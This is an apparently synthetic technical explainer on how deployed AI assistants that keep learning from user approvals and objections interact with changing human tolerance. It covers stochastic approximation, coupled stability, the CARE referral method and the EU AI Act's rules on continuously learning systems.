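# Coupled Learning Loops in Deployed AI When Human Feedback Keeps Changing

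## Three learning loops that change each other's data

Some AI systems keep learning after release from their users' reactions. An assistant that answers someone's mail or edits their code may learn which actions the person objects to, and how likely an objection has to be before it should stop and ask. The person changes too, partly from working with the assistant. Each of these three processes is a loop in which an outcome slightly changes a number, and the new number then affects the next outcome. The loops interlock because each one produces the data from which another learns, or changes the quantity that another estimates. The mathematics of a single loop dates back to 1951 and is well established, but much less is certain about three interlocking loops when one of them is inside a person.

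Systems roughly like this already run at scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a code editor that predicts the programmer's next edit more than 400 million times a day. The company retrains the model on what users accept and reject, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next one. In a simplified form of the training rule, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The paper also reports that GitHub Copilot in 2022 used a separate score to decide whether to show a suggestion, and skipped any that scored below 15%. That score depended partly on whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. In both products, suggestions that aren't shown produce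 no accept-or-reject data.

### The running example

In an invented example, an assistant looks after one office worker's inbox, calendar and small purchases. For each case it proposes an action, such as declining an invitation or paying an invoice. A score learner estimates the probability s that the user would object. If s reaches a cut-off λ, the assistant refers the case to the user, who approves or objects. Below the cut-off the assistant acts alone, except that with a small probability, the exploration rate, it refers the case anyway.

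The score comes from a list of numbers z that describes the case and a list of weights θ: s = σ(θ·z), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After each case the weights move:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + a · r · (y − s) · z

Here r is 1 if the assistant referred the case and 0 if it did not, y is 1 if the user objected and 0 if the user approved, and a is a small step size. An objection to a case with a score of 0.2 gives a correction of +0.8, so similar cases score higher next time. An approval of the same case gives a correction of −0.2.

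The cut-off has its own learner, a threshold bandit ("bandit" is the usual name for a learner that sees the consequences only of the choices it made). Let c be the price of interrupting the user, as a fraction of the price of an unwanted action. Then

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + b · n · (c − y)

where b is another step size and n is 1 only for cases that score just above the cut-off. With c = 0.2, one unwanted action costs as much as five interruptions. The corrections balance when the user objects to 20% of the cases just above the cut-off, which is the point where asking and acting cost the same.

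The user's tolerance u is the third moving number:

u(t+1) = u(t) + k · (m(θ, λ) − u(t)) + e

The term m(θ, λ) is the tolerance the user would reach if the assistant kept behaving as it does now, k is the speed at which people adapt, and e is everything else that happens in the user's life. The user objects to a case with probability σ(w·z − u), where w describes what the user cares about. No engineer writes this update, which is a crude stand-in for psychology, and nobody observes u. If the list z includes a constant entry, the best weights θ are w with u subtracted from the weight on that entry, so whenever tolerance moves, the score learner's target moves by the same amount.

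### What changes what

The cut-off selects which cases produce labels. If 100 of 1,000 cases score above it and the exploration rate is 1%, the score learner gets 100 labels from above the cut-off and about 9 from the 900 cases below. If the logistic formula is exactly right, the only effect is that the learner has little evidence about low-scoring cases. If the formula is only approximate, as it will be in practice, the weights that best fit the referred cases differ from those that best fit all cases, so moving the cut-off changes the weights the learner moves toward. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published match to this design, in which both updates also stop whenever the agent acts alone.

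Selective feedback of this kind can let an error persist. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), one test agent could ask for clarification before acting but received no correction afterwards. When the users' preferences changed, the agent was systematically wrong but rarely asked, because it was still confident in the old preferences. It had no other way to learn that they had changed.

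The score determines which cases a given cut-off catches. If tolerance rises by 0.5, a case that used to draw an objection 20% of the time now draws one 13% of the time, and every score falls as the score learner catches up. A cut-off that stays at 0.20 then catches only cases that used to score 0.29 or more. This is correct if the user really has become more relaxed. But if misleading labels lowered the scores, the assistant stops asking about cases to which the user still objects up to 29% of the time, and the threshold bandit has to correct the error with labels from the same source.

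The assistant also changes the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act without an explicit request, models the user's goals, attention and readiness to be interrupted as a hidden state that each intervention can change. The best data on the direction of change come from coding agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between people who stay for hundreds of sessions and those who leave, rather than from changes in individual users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line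 users had written a standing permission that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Finally, the user produces the labels, and the same figures give reason to doubt that labels measure only tolerance. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the prompts in a session. About 17% of testers who saw it early in the session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The experiment compared different people working on an artificial project, and Anthropic published it to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check. Still, a drop that large is hard to explain by a change in what people want. Users may approve a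 command because they find it acceptable or because they didn't read it, and the score learner lowers the score in both cases.

It is unclear whether the three loops together amplify a disturbance or damp it. Lower scores lead to fewer referrals, which might restore the user's attention and bring the objections back, or might get the user used to not being asked.

### Learning by small corrections

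All three updates have the same form, which stochastic approximation theory studies. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced stochastic approximation in 1951 to find the x at which an unknown function M(x) equals a given number, when only noisy readings of M are available (as restated in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026). The threshold bandit has this problem, with M as the objection rate just above the cut-off and c as the given number.

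In the simplest case the readings are of the target itself:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η · (target(t) + noise(t) − x(t))

The step size η is the fraction of the difference between the reading and the estimate that is added to the estimate. If η is 0.1, the estimate is 0 and the reading is 3, the new estimate is 0.3. A larger η makes the estimate react faster but also fluctuate more. The noise averages to zero, so the average change in the estimate is η times the gap between the target and the estimate.

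All later calculations with this scalar model use the same numbers. The noise has variance 1, so a single reading is typically off by about 1. The target drifts by v = 0.001 per step, so it takes 1,000 steps to move that far. These values are assumed, not measured, and describe a user who changes slowly and gives very noisy feedback. The steadiness of the drift also matters. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) measures movement by summing the squares of the changes. By that measure, a steady drift over 1,000 steps counts as 0.001, while a single jump over the same distance counts as 1.

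Proofs about such recursions rely mainly on two conditions. The first is that the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together by at least some fixed factor. *Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2026) uses the standard result that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, a value that the update leaves unchanged. In the scalar model, two different estimates that receive the same reading end up 1 − η times as far apart, so the starting point soon has little effect. The second condition is zero-mean noise. Individual errors can be large, but the next error must average zero given everything that has happened so far. Reflexive approvals break this condition because they push every reading in the same direction, which creates a bias that averaging does not remove.

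The ODE method (for "ordinary differential equation") replaces the jagged path of the estimate with a smooth one. If the target is fixed, 100 steps with η = 0.01 close 63% of the gap on average. A smooth curve that obeys dx/dt = target − x closes the same 63% in one unit of time. The 100 independent errors, each scaled down by 0.01, mostly cancel and typically displace the estimate by at most about 0.1. With 10,000 steps of size 0.0001, the average progress is the same and the scatter drops to about 0.01. So for small steps one can study the smooth curve, which is far easier, and treat the recursion as a noisy copy of it. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists two requirements for proving convergence this way: the smooth path must be stable, and the noisy estimates must stay bounded.

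With several loops, the curve has several coordinates, and the average behind it is harder to determine. Hadavi, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Markovian Noise*, study a learner whose parameters influence the data it sees. The average correction at a given θ is then taken over the data that θ would eventually produce if held fixed, but the current data still partly reflect earlier values. Lamouri and colleagues allow the same dependence for two recursions at once, as with the score learner and the threshold bandit.

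### Why separate guarantees do not add up

"It works" can mean at least five different things to the people who prove theorems about such systems.

| Guarantee | What it promises for the assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The estimate approaches one value and the error shrinks to zero | Whether that value is still right after the user has changed |
| Bounded tracking error | The estimate stays within a known average distance of a moving target | The estimate never settles, and faster drift loosens the bound |
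| Regret | Total cost exceeds that of a comparison policy by at most a known amount | The comparison policy may itself be poor |
| Average error rate | Over a long run, the assistant misses at most a set share of the cases to which the user would have objected | The misses may all fall in one week, or on one kind of case |
| Stability | A disturbance stays small or dies out | The system may be stable in a bad place |

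Error bounds exist for a single learning loop. Chandak proves convergence for contractions with zero-mean noise and shrinking step sizes. After k steps, the mean squared error is at most C/(k + K), where C and K are constants. Khodadadian bounds the tracking error by the sum of three terms, which account for the initial error, the noise and the lag behind the moving target.

But in the coupled system, every such theorem depends on assumptions about the other loops. The score learner has a fixed target only if the user has stopped changing, and the threshold bandit faces a fixed problem only if the score has stopped changing. The theorems therefore don't establish what happens when all three loops are changing at once.

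Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, has an example in two lines:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂·x₁²

dx₂/dt = −x₂

In this example, x₂ affects x₁, but x₁ does not affect x₂. The second quantity, x₂, always decays to zero, and when x₂ is zero, x₁ also decays to zero from any starting value. If both start at 1, both decay to zero. If both start at 2, x₁ reaches infinity at time 0.35, before x₂ has decayed enough to prevent it.

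In the assistant, the influence runs in a circle, so even checking the loops in pairs is not enough. Suppose the values for the score, the cut-off and the tolerance are their distances from a common resting point, with signs chosen so that a rise in each pushes up the next. Each value moves toward 1.2 times the current value of the one before it, with a step size of 0.01. If any one is held fixed, the other two settle, but when all three change, a common deviation grows by a factor of 1.002 per step, or more than sevenfold over 1,000 steps. Real scores must stay between 0 and 1, so the growth would end at some extreme, such as an assistant that refers nothing. If one of the three influences has the opposite sign, the loops counteract disturbances and become unstable only when the multiplier is above about 2, in which case the values swing more and more widely.

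*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) gives a condition under which any number of coupled systems are stable as a whole, provided each is stable under bounded disturbance. For a simple circle, the product of the gains must be below one. This condition ignores the sign of the influences, so it rejects some circles that are stable. Khodadadian extends the tracking bound to two coupled linear recursions, and assumes a single measure of distance in which the combined state shrinks at every step. In the assistant, both conditions depend on how strongly the user reacts to being asked less often, which no engineer sets and hardly anyone has measured. Some guarantees survive the coupling, usually because they are weaker. For example, the bound of Kiyani and colleagues on the average rate of missed referrals holds however the score behaves.

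Researchers have given five broad answers to the question of what can still be proved. The first is to let the system converge, with shrinking steps or periodic retraining. The second is to keep the step size constant and track the moving target. The third is to run the loops at such different speeds that each can be analyzed as if the others were frozen or already settled. The fourth is to drop the requirement of good estimates and instead bound the average error under any drift. The fifth is to model people as part of the system. The choice among them depends on three disputed questions of fact: how fast people change compared with the system, whether the errors in their feedback average out, and whether feedback still arrives from the cases that the system now decides alone.

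## Letting the system converge: shrinking steps and periodic retraining

If an AI system stops changing, other people can check it. A tester can run the assistant on a few hundred cases on Monday, and users will get the same assistant on Friday. An auditor can rerun a decision from last spring and get the same answer. If the weights and the cut-off change after every case, test results describe an earlier version of the system.

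Product regulation relies on this kind of checking. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also defines testing data as data for independently evaluating a system before it goes on the market. Both rules are easiest to apply to a system that has a single accuracy to measure.

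Settling would also make the coupled system much easier to analyze. Once the score and the cut-off stop changing, the assistant behaves the same way every day, so the tolerance the user is heading toward also stays fixed.

### What the step sizes have to do

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved that repeated noisy corrections find a fixed target if the step sizes η(1), η(2), η(3) and so on meet two conditions:

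η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … = ∞

η(1)² + η(2)² + η(3)² + … < ∞

Steps of size 1/k, where k is the number of corrections so far, meet both conditions. The sum of the steps, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, while the sum of their squares is about 1.64.

The proof tracks b, the mean squared distance between the estimate and the target. A correction with step size η changes b by η²·e − 2η·d, where e is the average squared gap between a reading and its desired value, and d measures how strongly the readings pull the estimate toward the target. The first term is the error added by noise, and the second is the progress toward the target. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, noise adds only a finite amount of error in total, so b has to level off. It can't level off above zero, because a lasting error would keep d above some positive value, and steps with an infinite sum would then eventually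 push b below zero, which is impossible.

If the steps shrink too fast, the estimate never reaches the right value. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error in the scalar model never goes away. If the step stays at 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating because the error in each new reading enters it with a weight of 0.1. The condition that the squared steps have a finite sum is stricter than necessary, though. *A New Optimal Stepsize For Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2014) proves mean-square convergence in its simplest model for step sizes that go to zero but have an infinite sum.

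Robbins and Monro also describe a threshold learner almost identical to the assistant's. An experimenter picks a dose, sees only whether the specimen responds, and moves the next dose by η(α − y), where α is the desired response rate and y is 1 for a response and 0 otherwise. The threshold bandit updates its threshold the same way, with objections in place of responses. The proof carries over if cases with higher scores draw more objections and the objection rate at each score stays fixed. In the assistant, the score learner and the user both change that rate.

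In practice, steps of 1/k are often a poor choice even for a fixed target. Suppose the scores are so uninformative that raising the cut-off by 0.1 raises the objection rate just above it by only 0.01. After 10,000 corrections, steps of 1/k leave 37% of the initial error, while steps of 1/k^(2/3), which shrink more slowly, leave 0.2%. The larger steps also make the result noisier. In the scalar model, the typical error after 10,000 readings is 0.033 with these steps, compared with 0.01 with steps of 1/k.

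Iterate averaging removes most of that extra noise. The learner keeps its larger steps, but the system uses the average of all the estimates so far, which brings the typical error back to about 0.01. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (2024) shows more generally that the mean squared error of the average falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of readings, and that no faster rate is possible. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, writes the averaging as a second, slower loop with steps of 2/(k + 1), which gives later estimates more weight, and proves the same rate. With averaging, the engineer doesn't have to know in advance how strongly the readings respond to the estimate.

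### When the target moves

With steps of 1/k, the estimate in the scalar model is the plain average of all readings so far, so a reading from the first day counts as much as one from today. If the target moves by v per step, the estimate trails it by about vk/2 after k readings, because the average of the target's past positions is roughly where it was halfway through. With v = 0.001, the lag is 0.5 after 1,000 readings and 5 after 10,000. The estimate is most accurate after about 126 readings, when its typical error is 0.11, and further readings make it worse on average.

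If the user grows stricter at this rate, the estimate lags by 5 after 10,000 labels, and a case that the assistant scores at 1% actually draws an objection 60% of the time. The learner would still seem to have converged, because by then the estimate moves by only about 0.0005 per reading. If the user instead changes suddenly, by taking a job with stricter rules after 10,000 labels, the estimate needs another 10,000 labels to move halfway to the new standard.

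Shrinking steps can still converge on a moving target if the drift per step fades faster than the step size. *A Dynamic Stochastic Approximation Method* (Dupac, 1965) studies this problem for production processes whose best setting moves during the search. The analysis uses a lemma by K. L. Chung. Suppose each step removes a fraction c/k^s of the error, with s between 0 and 1, and the drift adds new error of c′/k^t. The remaining error is then of order k^(s−t), which goes to zero only if t is greater than s. With steps of 1/k^(2/3) and a constant drift of 0.001 per step, the lag grows to about 0.45 after 10,000 readings. If the drift instead fades as 0.001/k, the lag goes to zero even though the target never stops moving.

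Part of a user's drift may fade in this way. If the score and the cut-off settle, the user's tolerance approaches a single level, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at each step, so this part of the drift shrinks faster than any of these step sizes. The rest comes from new colleagues, changed budgets and other events outside the assistant's control, and there is no reason for these to become rarer the longer a learner runs.

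A forecast can help when the movement is regular. Dupac's modified scheme works for a target whose position is a linear or nearly linear function of time. If the trend has random shocks, however, one can usually prove only that the error stays bounded. Another compromise is to shrink the steps for a while and then stop shrinking them. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, split the error into parts due to incomplete optimization, noise and drift. They found that when drift is small relative to noise, reducing the step size in stages makes a gradient method track significantly better. The scalar model, with a drift of 0.001 and a noise of about 1, is probably such a case, but the reduction has to end before it adds more error from lag than it removes from noise.

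### Freezing and retraining

In practice, convergence means training a model until it settles, freezing it, releasing it, and later replacing it with one trained on newer data. Between releases, the target moves away from the frozen model by v per case, so staleness grows to v times the release interval. Each release resets it, whereas the lag of a running average keeps growing. With v = 0.001 and a new version every 1,000 cases, staleness reaches 1. If the user has become stricter, a case the model scores at 20% then draws an objection about 40% of the time. A new version also starts slightly behind because its training data are already somewhat old.

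Shorter intervals reduce staleness but leave less time for testing. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 checked cases with no errors. In the scalar model, the user moves by 0.3 in that time. A product with one shared model can avoid this tradeoff. Cursor's editor, for example, makes at least 25 million predictions during each retraining cycle. An assistant that learns one person's tolerance has to get all 300 cases from that person's inbox.

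Freezing also doesn't break the loops between score, cut-off and user, because the old version chose the cases that produced the new version's labels, and the user has adapted to the old version. In the earlier example, each value in the circle moves toward 1.2 times the one before it. If each value settles fully before the next one responds, one round multiplies a deviation by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7. The deviation would then keep growing from release to release, even though each release would pass its own test.

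### CARE: a guarantee while the model keeps learning

The model may not need to stop changing at all. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a system that keeps learning from referrals while guaranteeing a maximum error rate at every step. CARE makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a workplace video shows a hazard, and works with any AI model that outputs a probability and a confidence score.

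CARE first corrects the AI with a rectifier. This is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here estimates the gap between the AI's judgment and the human's, and how uncertain that estimate is. A linear part captures errors common to all cases. The rest lets one human answer correct the AI on related cases, so correcting a misjudged pedestrian at one intersection improves decisions at similar ones. The rectifier also replaces the AI's confidence, which helps if the AI is overconfident.

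CARE then sends the human the cases where the model's confidence is at or below a calibrated threshold, the reverse of how the assistant's objection score is used. It keeps several copies of the model, each trained without one part of the human answers, and checks each copy on the part it has not seen. Confident mistakes and disagreement among the copies both raise the threshold, so it differs from case to case.

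The answers are a biased sample because the system chose which cases to refer. CARE corrects for this by weighting past cases. The weight of a past case is the probability that it arrived last, for someone who knows all the cases, including today's, but not their order. To calculate this probability, CARE replays its referral rule on reordered histories and works out how likely the recorded choices would have been in each. If the rule had never changed, a case half as likely to be referred as another would get twice its weight.

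Because of the replays, CARE has a separate rule for active queries, which are cases it refers in order to learn. The safety threshold exists only after calibration, so if calibration had to replay it, each replay would need its own calibrations, and the computation could grow exponentially. The active rule avoids this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Between checkpoints, only answers to active queries update the model. Answers to safety referrals decide those cases but aren't used to update the model until the next checkpoint, when CARE refits the rectifier and the calibration with all the answers. In the experiments, the first checkpoint comes after 32 new answers and the gaps then double up to 2,048, so full retraining becomes less frequent.

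Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any chosen tolerance ε, the final decision, whether made by the AI or the human, is wrong with probability at most ε at every time step, however bad the rectifier is. Methods that allow arbitrary drift usually control only the error averaged over time. But the probability in CARE's theorem is an average over cases and possible histories, so errors could still concentrate on one kind of case.

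The experiments compare CARE with a static version, frozen after an initial batch of labels, and with selective escalation, which calibrates the AI's original confidence and corrects nothing. At a 5% tolerance, the human received these shares of all cases:

| Task | CARE | Static CARE | Selective escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace hazards (iSafetyBench) | 21.7% | 26.7% | 57.1% |
| Hate speech (HateBench, one of eight detectors) | 21.5% | 28.3% | 54.0% |
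| Driving collisions (nuPlan) | 26.6% | 45.8% | 50.3% |
| Robot commands (ASIMOV) | 50.8% | 60.3% | 90.5% |

The shares for the two frozen methods include the initial batch, which was 10% of all cases in the first two tasks and 20% in the others. On iSafetyBench, which has 1,100 video clips, CARE's final error was 3.79%. The large gap between CARE and selective escalation there is partly due to the AI's stated confidence, which was an unreliable input. When confidence was calculated from the AI's probabilities instead, the shares were 24.8% and 35.1%.

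The static version is the better test of freezing. Over the whole iSafetyBench run, it referred only 5 percentage points more clips than CARE did, so most of the saving came from the rectifier and the calibration, which a frozen system can also have. But the gap grew over time. Over the last 100 clips, CARE referred 6.9% and the static version 16.0%. Without human help, CARE's model would have been wrong on 4.8% of those clips and the static version's on 9.4%.

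The tests support the theorem less directly than they seem to. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues merged the active queries with the safety referrals, which are separate in the theory, and approximated the replays. On HateBench, the eight detectors' average errors ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so at least one slightly exceeded the tolerance. Fixed reference labels stood in for the human in every task except driving, which used a more detailed simulation, so nobody's preferences changed during a run.

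The theorem, too, assumes that preferences don't change, although CARE lets the model change freely. The cases and labels must form an i.i.d. stream, meaning that each is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the human must always be right.

Under drift, the proof fails at the step that calculates the weights. The likelihood of a reordered history is the probability of the cases and their labels, multiplied by the probability that the system would have referred the cases it did refer. In an i.i.d. stream, the first factor is the same for every order, so it cancels. The second can be computed because CARE's referral rule is known. If preferences drift, the first factor depends on the order and no longer cancels.

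For example, suppose a user objects to a certain kind of invoice 20% of the time in January and 50% of the time in June. Of two such invoices, one from each month, exactly one drew an objection. The probability of an approval in January and an objection in June is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. So there is an 80% chance that the objection came from June. If the referral rule treats both invoices alike, CARE assigns each possibility 50%. It therefore underestimates how often the user objects now and sets the threshold too low.

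An engineer who knew both objection rates could include them in the weights, but nobody observes the user's tolerance. Zhang and colleagues allow for weights with a known maximum error by raising the threshold, which could perhaps also compensate for a little drift. But at a 5% tolerance, the weights can be off by at most 2.5 percentage points in total before the system has to refer everything, and in the invoice example they are off by 30.

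The assumption about correct labels matters because the proof counts every referred case as error-free. On iSafetyBench, 21.7% of cases were referred. If the human decided 10% of those wrongly, those mistakes alone would add about 2 percentage points to the error rate.

### What the EU AI Act asks of systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate the risk that possibly biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must counter any such feedback loop with suitable measures. The Article sets no numerical limit, names no method and doesn't require the system to settle. The inbox assistant's selective feedback, which can let a low score persist, fits the description of a feedback loop well, but the assistant would probably not count as high-risk, a category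 that includes uses such as remote biometric identification.

These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to the safety laws listed in Annex I. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Most high-risk systems released before those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

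The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. A provider may therefore be able to certify a learning rule together with limits on what it can change. It is uncertain how much continued learning this would allow, because a provider can fix the rule in advance but not the labels that users will supply. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds the requirements for such devices unclear. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also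 identify legal problems and gaps in Article 15.

Such an assessment could use a result like CARE's theorem as evidence, since the theorem covers every future version of the model. The provider would also have to show that users' preferences and the mix of cases stay the same, which is much harder. Freezing the model doesn't remove this problem, because Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and a frozen model becomes less accurate as its users change.

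## Tracking with a constant step size

A learner with a constant step size closes the same fraction of the gap between its estimate and each new label, even in its third year. It can therefore follow a user who changes, but it also keeps reacting to noise, so its estimate doesn't converge. Theoretical results instead bound the estimate's average distance from the moving target.

### The case against settling

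Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In what they call measurable deployment, the system is too limited to find or represent the best behavior, but after release it still receives a signal that shows how well it is doing. They argue that a system that ignores this signal performs worse than it could, because any fixed policy goes out of date. The system's own actions change the world, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. The world also changes by itself, the people in charge revise their goals, and situations come up that training never covered. With periodic retraining, performance therefore declines between updates and recovers after each one.

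In the scalar model, the sawtooth has a typical error of about 0.58 when a new version comes out every 1,000 cases, as in the earlier example, even if every new version starts out perfect. If every case produces a label, the best constant step size reduces this to about 0.11.

The commercial evidence is encouraging but doesn't isolate the benefit of continual learning. Cursor's retrained editor showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, but better training data could explain much of that. Cursor also releases frozen versions, although it does so very often. Lyft's ride-matching system, which started updating itself from live results in 2021, brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Even after testing it by switching between algorithms in production, Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

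An older argument for tracking applies even if the world doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) describes an agent that wanders over black and white squares and predicts the color of the square it is on, using one adjustable number. Both colors are equally common but come in long blocks. Any learner that converges ends up predicting a 50% chance of each color, whereas a tracking learner soon predicts the color of the current block. Tracking had the same advantage in computer Go.

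The inbox assistant could face a similar problem. Suppose a user objects to 50% of proposed meetings in deadline weeks and 10% in other weeks, both kinds of week are equally common, and the list z has no entry for deadlines. The best fixed score is 30%, which is wrong every week. A tracker can move between the two rates, but so could a fixed model with an entry for deadlines. The need for endless learning therefore depends on the learner as well as the world. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes this dependence by defining a problem as continual, relative to a given set of behaviors that agents could settle on, if the best agents never stop searching.

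Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning, but argue that people, rather than the system, decide when it happens. They also consider the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. They reply that such a policy will degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. That is true, but it doesn't show that the risks are larger than those of a system that changes after every label. Their claim also covers only systems with a trustworthy feedback signal. The assistant only partly meets that condition, because feedback is selective and some approvals are reflexive.

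### Noise against lag

The cost of tracking in the scalar model follows from a short calculation. Let e be the estimate minus the target. The target moves by v at each step, so

e(t+1) = (1 − η) · e(t) + η · noise(t) − v

The average of e settles where the correction per step equals the drift per step. That happens when the estimate is v/η behind, which is the lag. The random part of e has a variance V. Each step multiplies V by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so V settles at ησ²/(2 − η), or about ησ²/2 for small steps. Together:

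mean squared error ≈ ησ²/2 + (v/η)²

A larger step increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step:

η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

With v = 0.001 and σ = 1, the best step size is about 0.016. The mean squared error is then about 0.012, two thirds of it from noise, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.11. With an error of that size, a case the assistant scores at 20% actually draws an objection between about 18% and 22% of the time.

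| Step size | Typical error from noise | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.016 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The running average of all readings reached the same error of 0.11 after 126 readings, then got worse as its memory grew. A constant step size keeps the memory at roughly 126 readings.

The step size doesn't need to be exact. Doubling the best step size raises the typical error by 19%, and halving it raises the error by 29%. The gap is wider for large mistakes. A step ten times too big gives a typical error of about 0.29, and one ten times too small gives 0.63, so an engineer who has to guess is safer guessing high.

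The error also depends only weakly on the speed of drift. At the best step size, the mean squared error grows as v^(2/3), so if a user changes ten times more slowly, it falls only about 4.6-fold, and the typical error falls from 0.11 to 0.05. Slower drift permits a smaller step, but the smaller step adds lag, which offsets part of the gain.

The best achievable error depends on drift per label, not per case. If 1,000 cases yield 109 labels, as in the earlier example, the user drifts about nine times as far between labels as between cases, and the best achievable error rises to 0.23.

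### Bounds for a wider class of learners

Khodadadian proves a similar result for estimates with many coordinates. The target at each step is the fixed point of a linear map plus a constant, and the map brings any two points closer by a factor of at most 1 − κ. For T steps,

total squared error ≤ D²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/(κ(2 − ηκ)) + W/(ηκ)²

The first term comes from starting at a distance D from the target. The second comes from noise, where τ measures how much the errors are correlated over time and equals 1 if they are independent. The third comes from lag, where W is the sum of the squared movements of the target. The scalar model has κ = 1, τ = 1 and W = v²T, so dividing the bound by T gives exactly the noise and lag terms derived above, plus a starting term that shrinks as T grows. A weaker pull toward the target raises the bound, which at its tuned step size is about 22 times as high with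 κ = 0.1 as with κ = 1.

The lag term is accurate for a steady drift but very pessimistic for a jump. After a jump of 1, the error decays by 1.6% per step, and the squared errors add up to about 32, while the bound allows nearly 4,000. Measured by W, a jump is 1,000 times worse than a steady drift over the same distance, but the actual error is only about eight times larger.

The theorem also assumes that the sequence of targets is fixed in advance, so it covers drift caused by changes in the user's life but not drift caused by the assistant.

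Could a cleverer method do much better? For a scalar target and Gaussian noise, Khodadadian proves that over a wide range of W, every method has a worst-case total error of at least a constant times

(σ²T)^(2/3) · W^(1/3) / κ^(4/3)

and a tuned constant step achieves at most a constant times the same expression. The lower bound holds even for a method that sees all the data, including readings from after the moment in question, before it estimates anything.

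Hindsight helps when the drift is steady, because an average centered on the moment in question has no lag. But suppose the target moves in 100-step blocks, and a coin toss decides whether it rises by 0.001 per step for 50 steps and then returns, or falls and then returns. The 100 readings from a block are so noisy that the best possible test identifies the direction only about 61% of the time. Readings from later blocks don't help, because each block has its own coin toss. Every method, with or without hindsight, is left with a typical error of about 0.03.

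Longer blocks would make each movement larger but easier to detect. The hardest case is the block length at which a movement is just large enough to matter but still slightly too small to detect. Solving for that length gives the exponents 2/3 and 1/3 in the formula.

The two bounds scale in the same way but differ greatly in size. With the scalar model's numbers, the upper bound is 0.02 per step and the lower bound is 0.0000024, so the theorem does not rule out a much better method in practice. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, describes a randomly drifting scalar target for which no agent can outperform the constant-step rule with the right step size.

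Correlated noise makes tracking harder. A user in a bad mood may object more often all afternoon, so neighboring labels share the same error even if moods average out over months. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.8 and decays geometrically, τ is 9. The best step in the scalar model then falls from 0.016 to about 0.008, and the typical error doubles to about 0.23. In general, the mean squared error grows with τ^(2/3). Khodadadian shows that, over a certain range of W, no method can avoid this factor, even when the correlation is known exactly.

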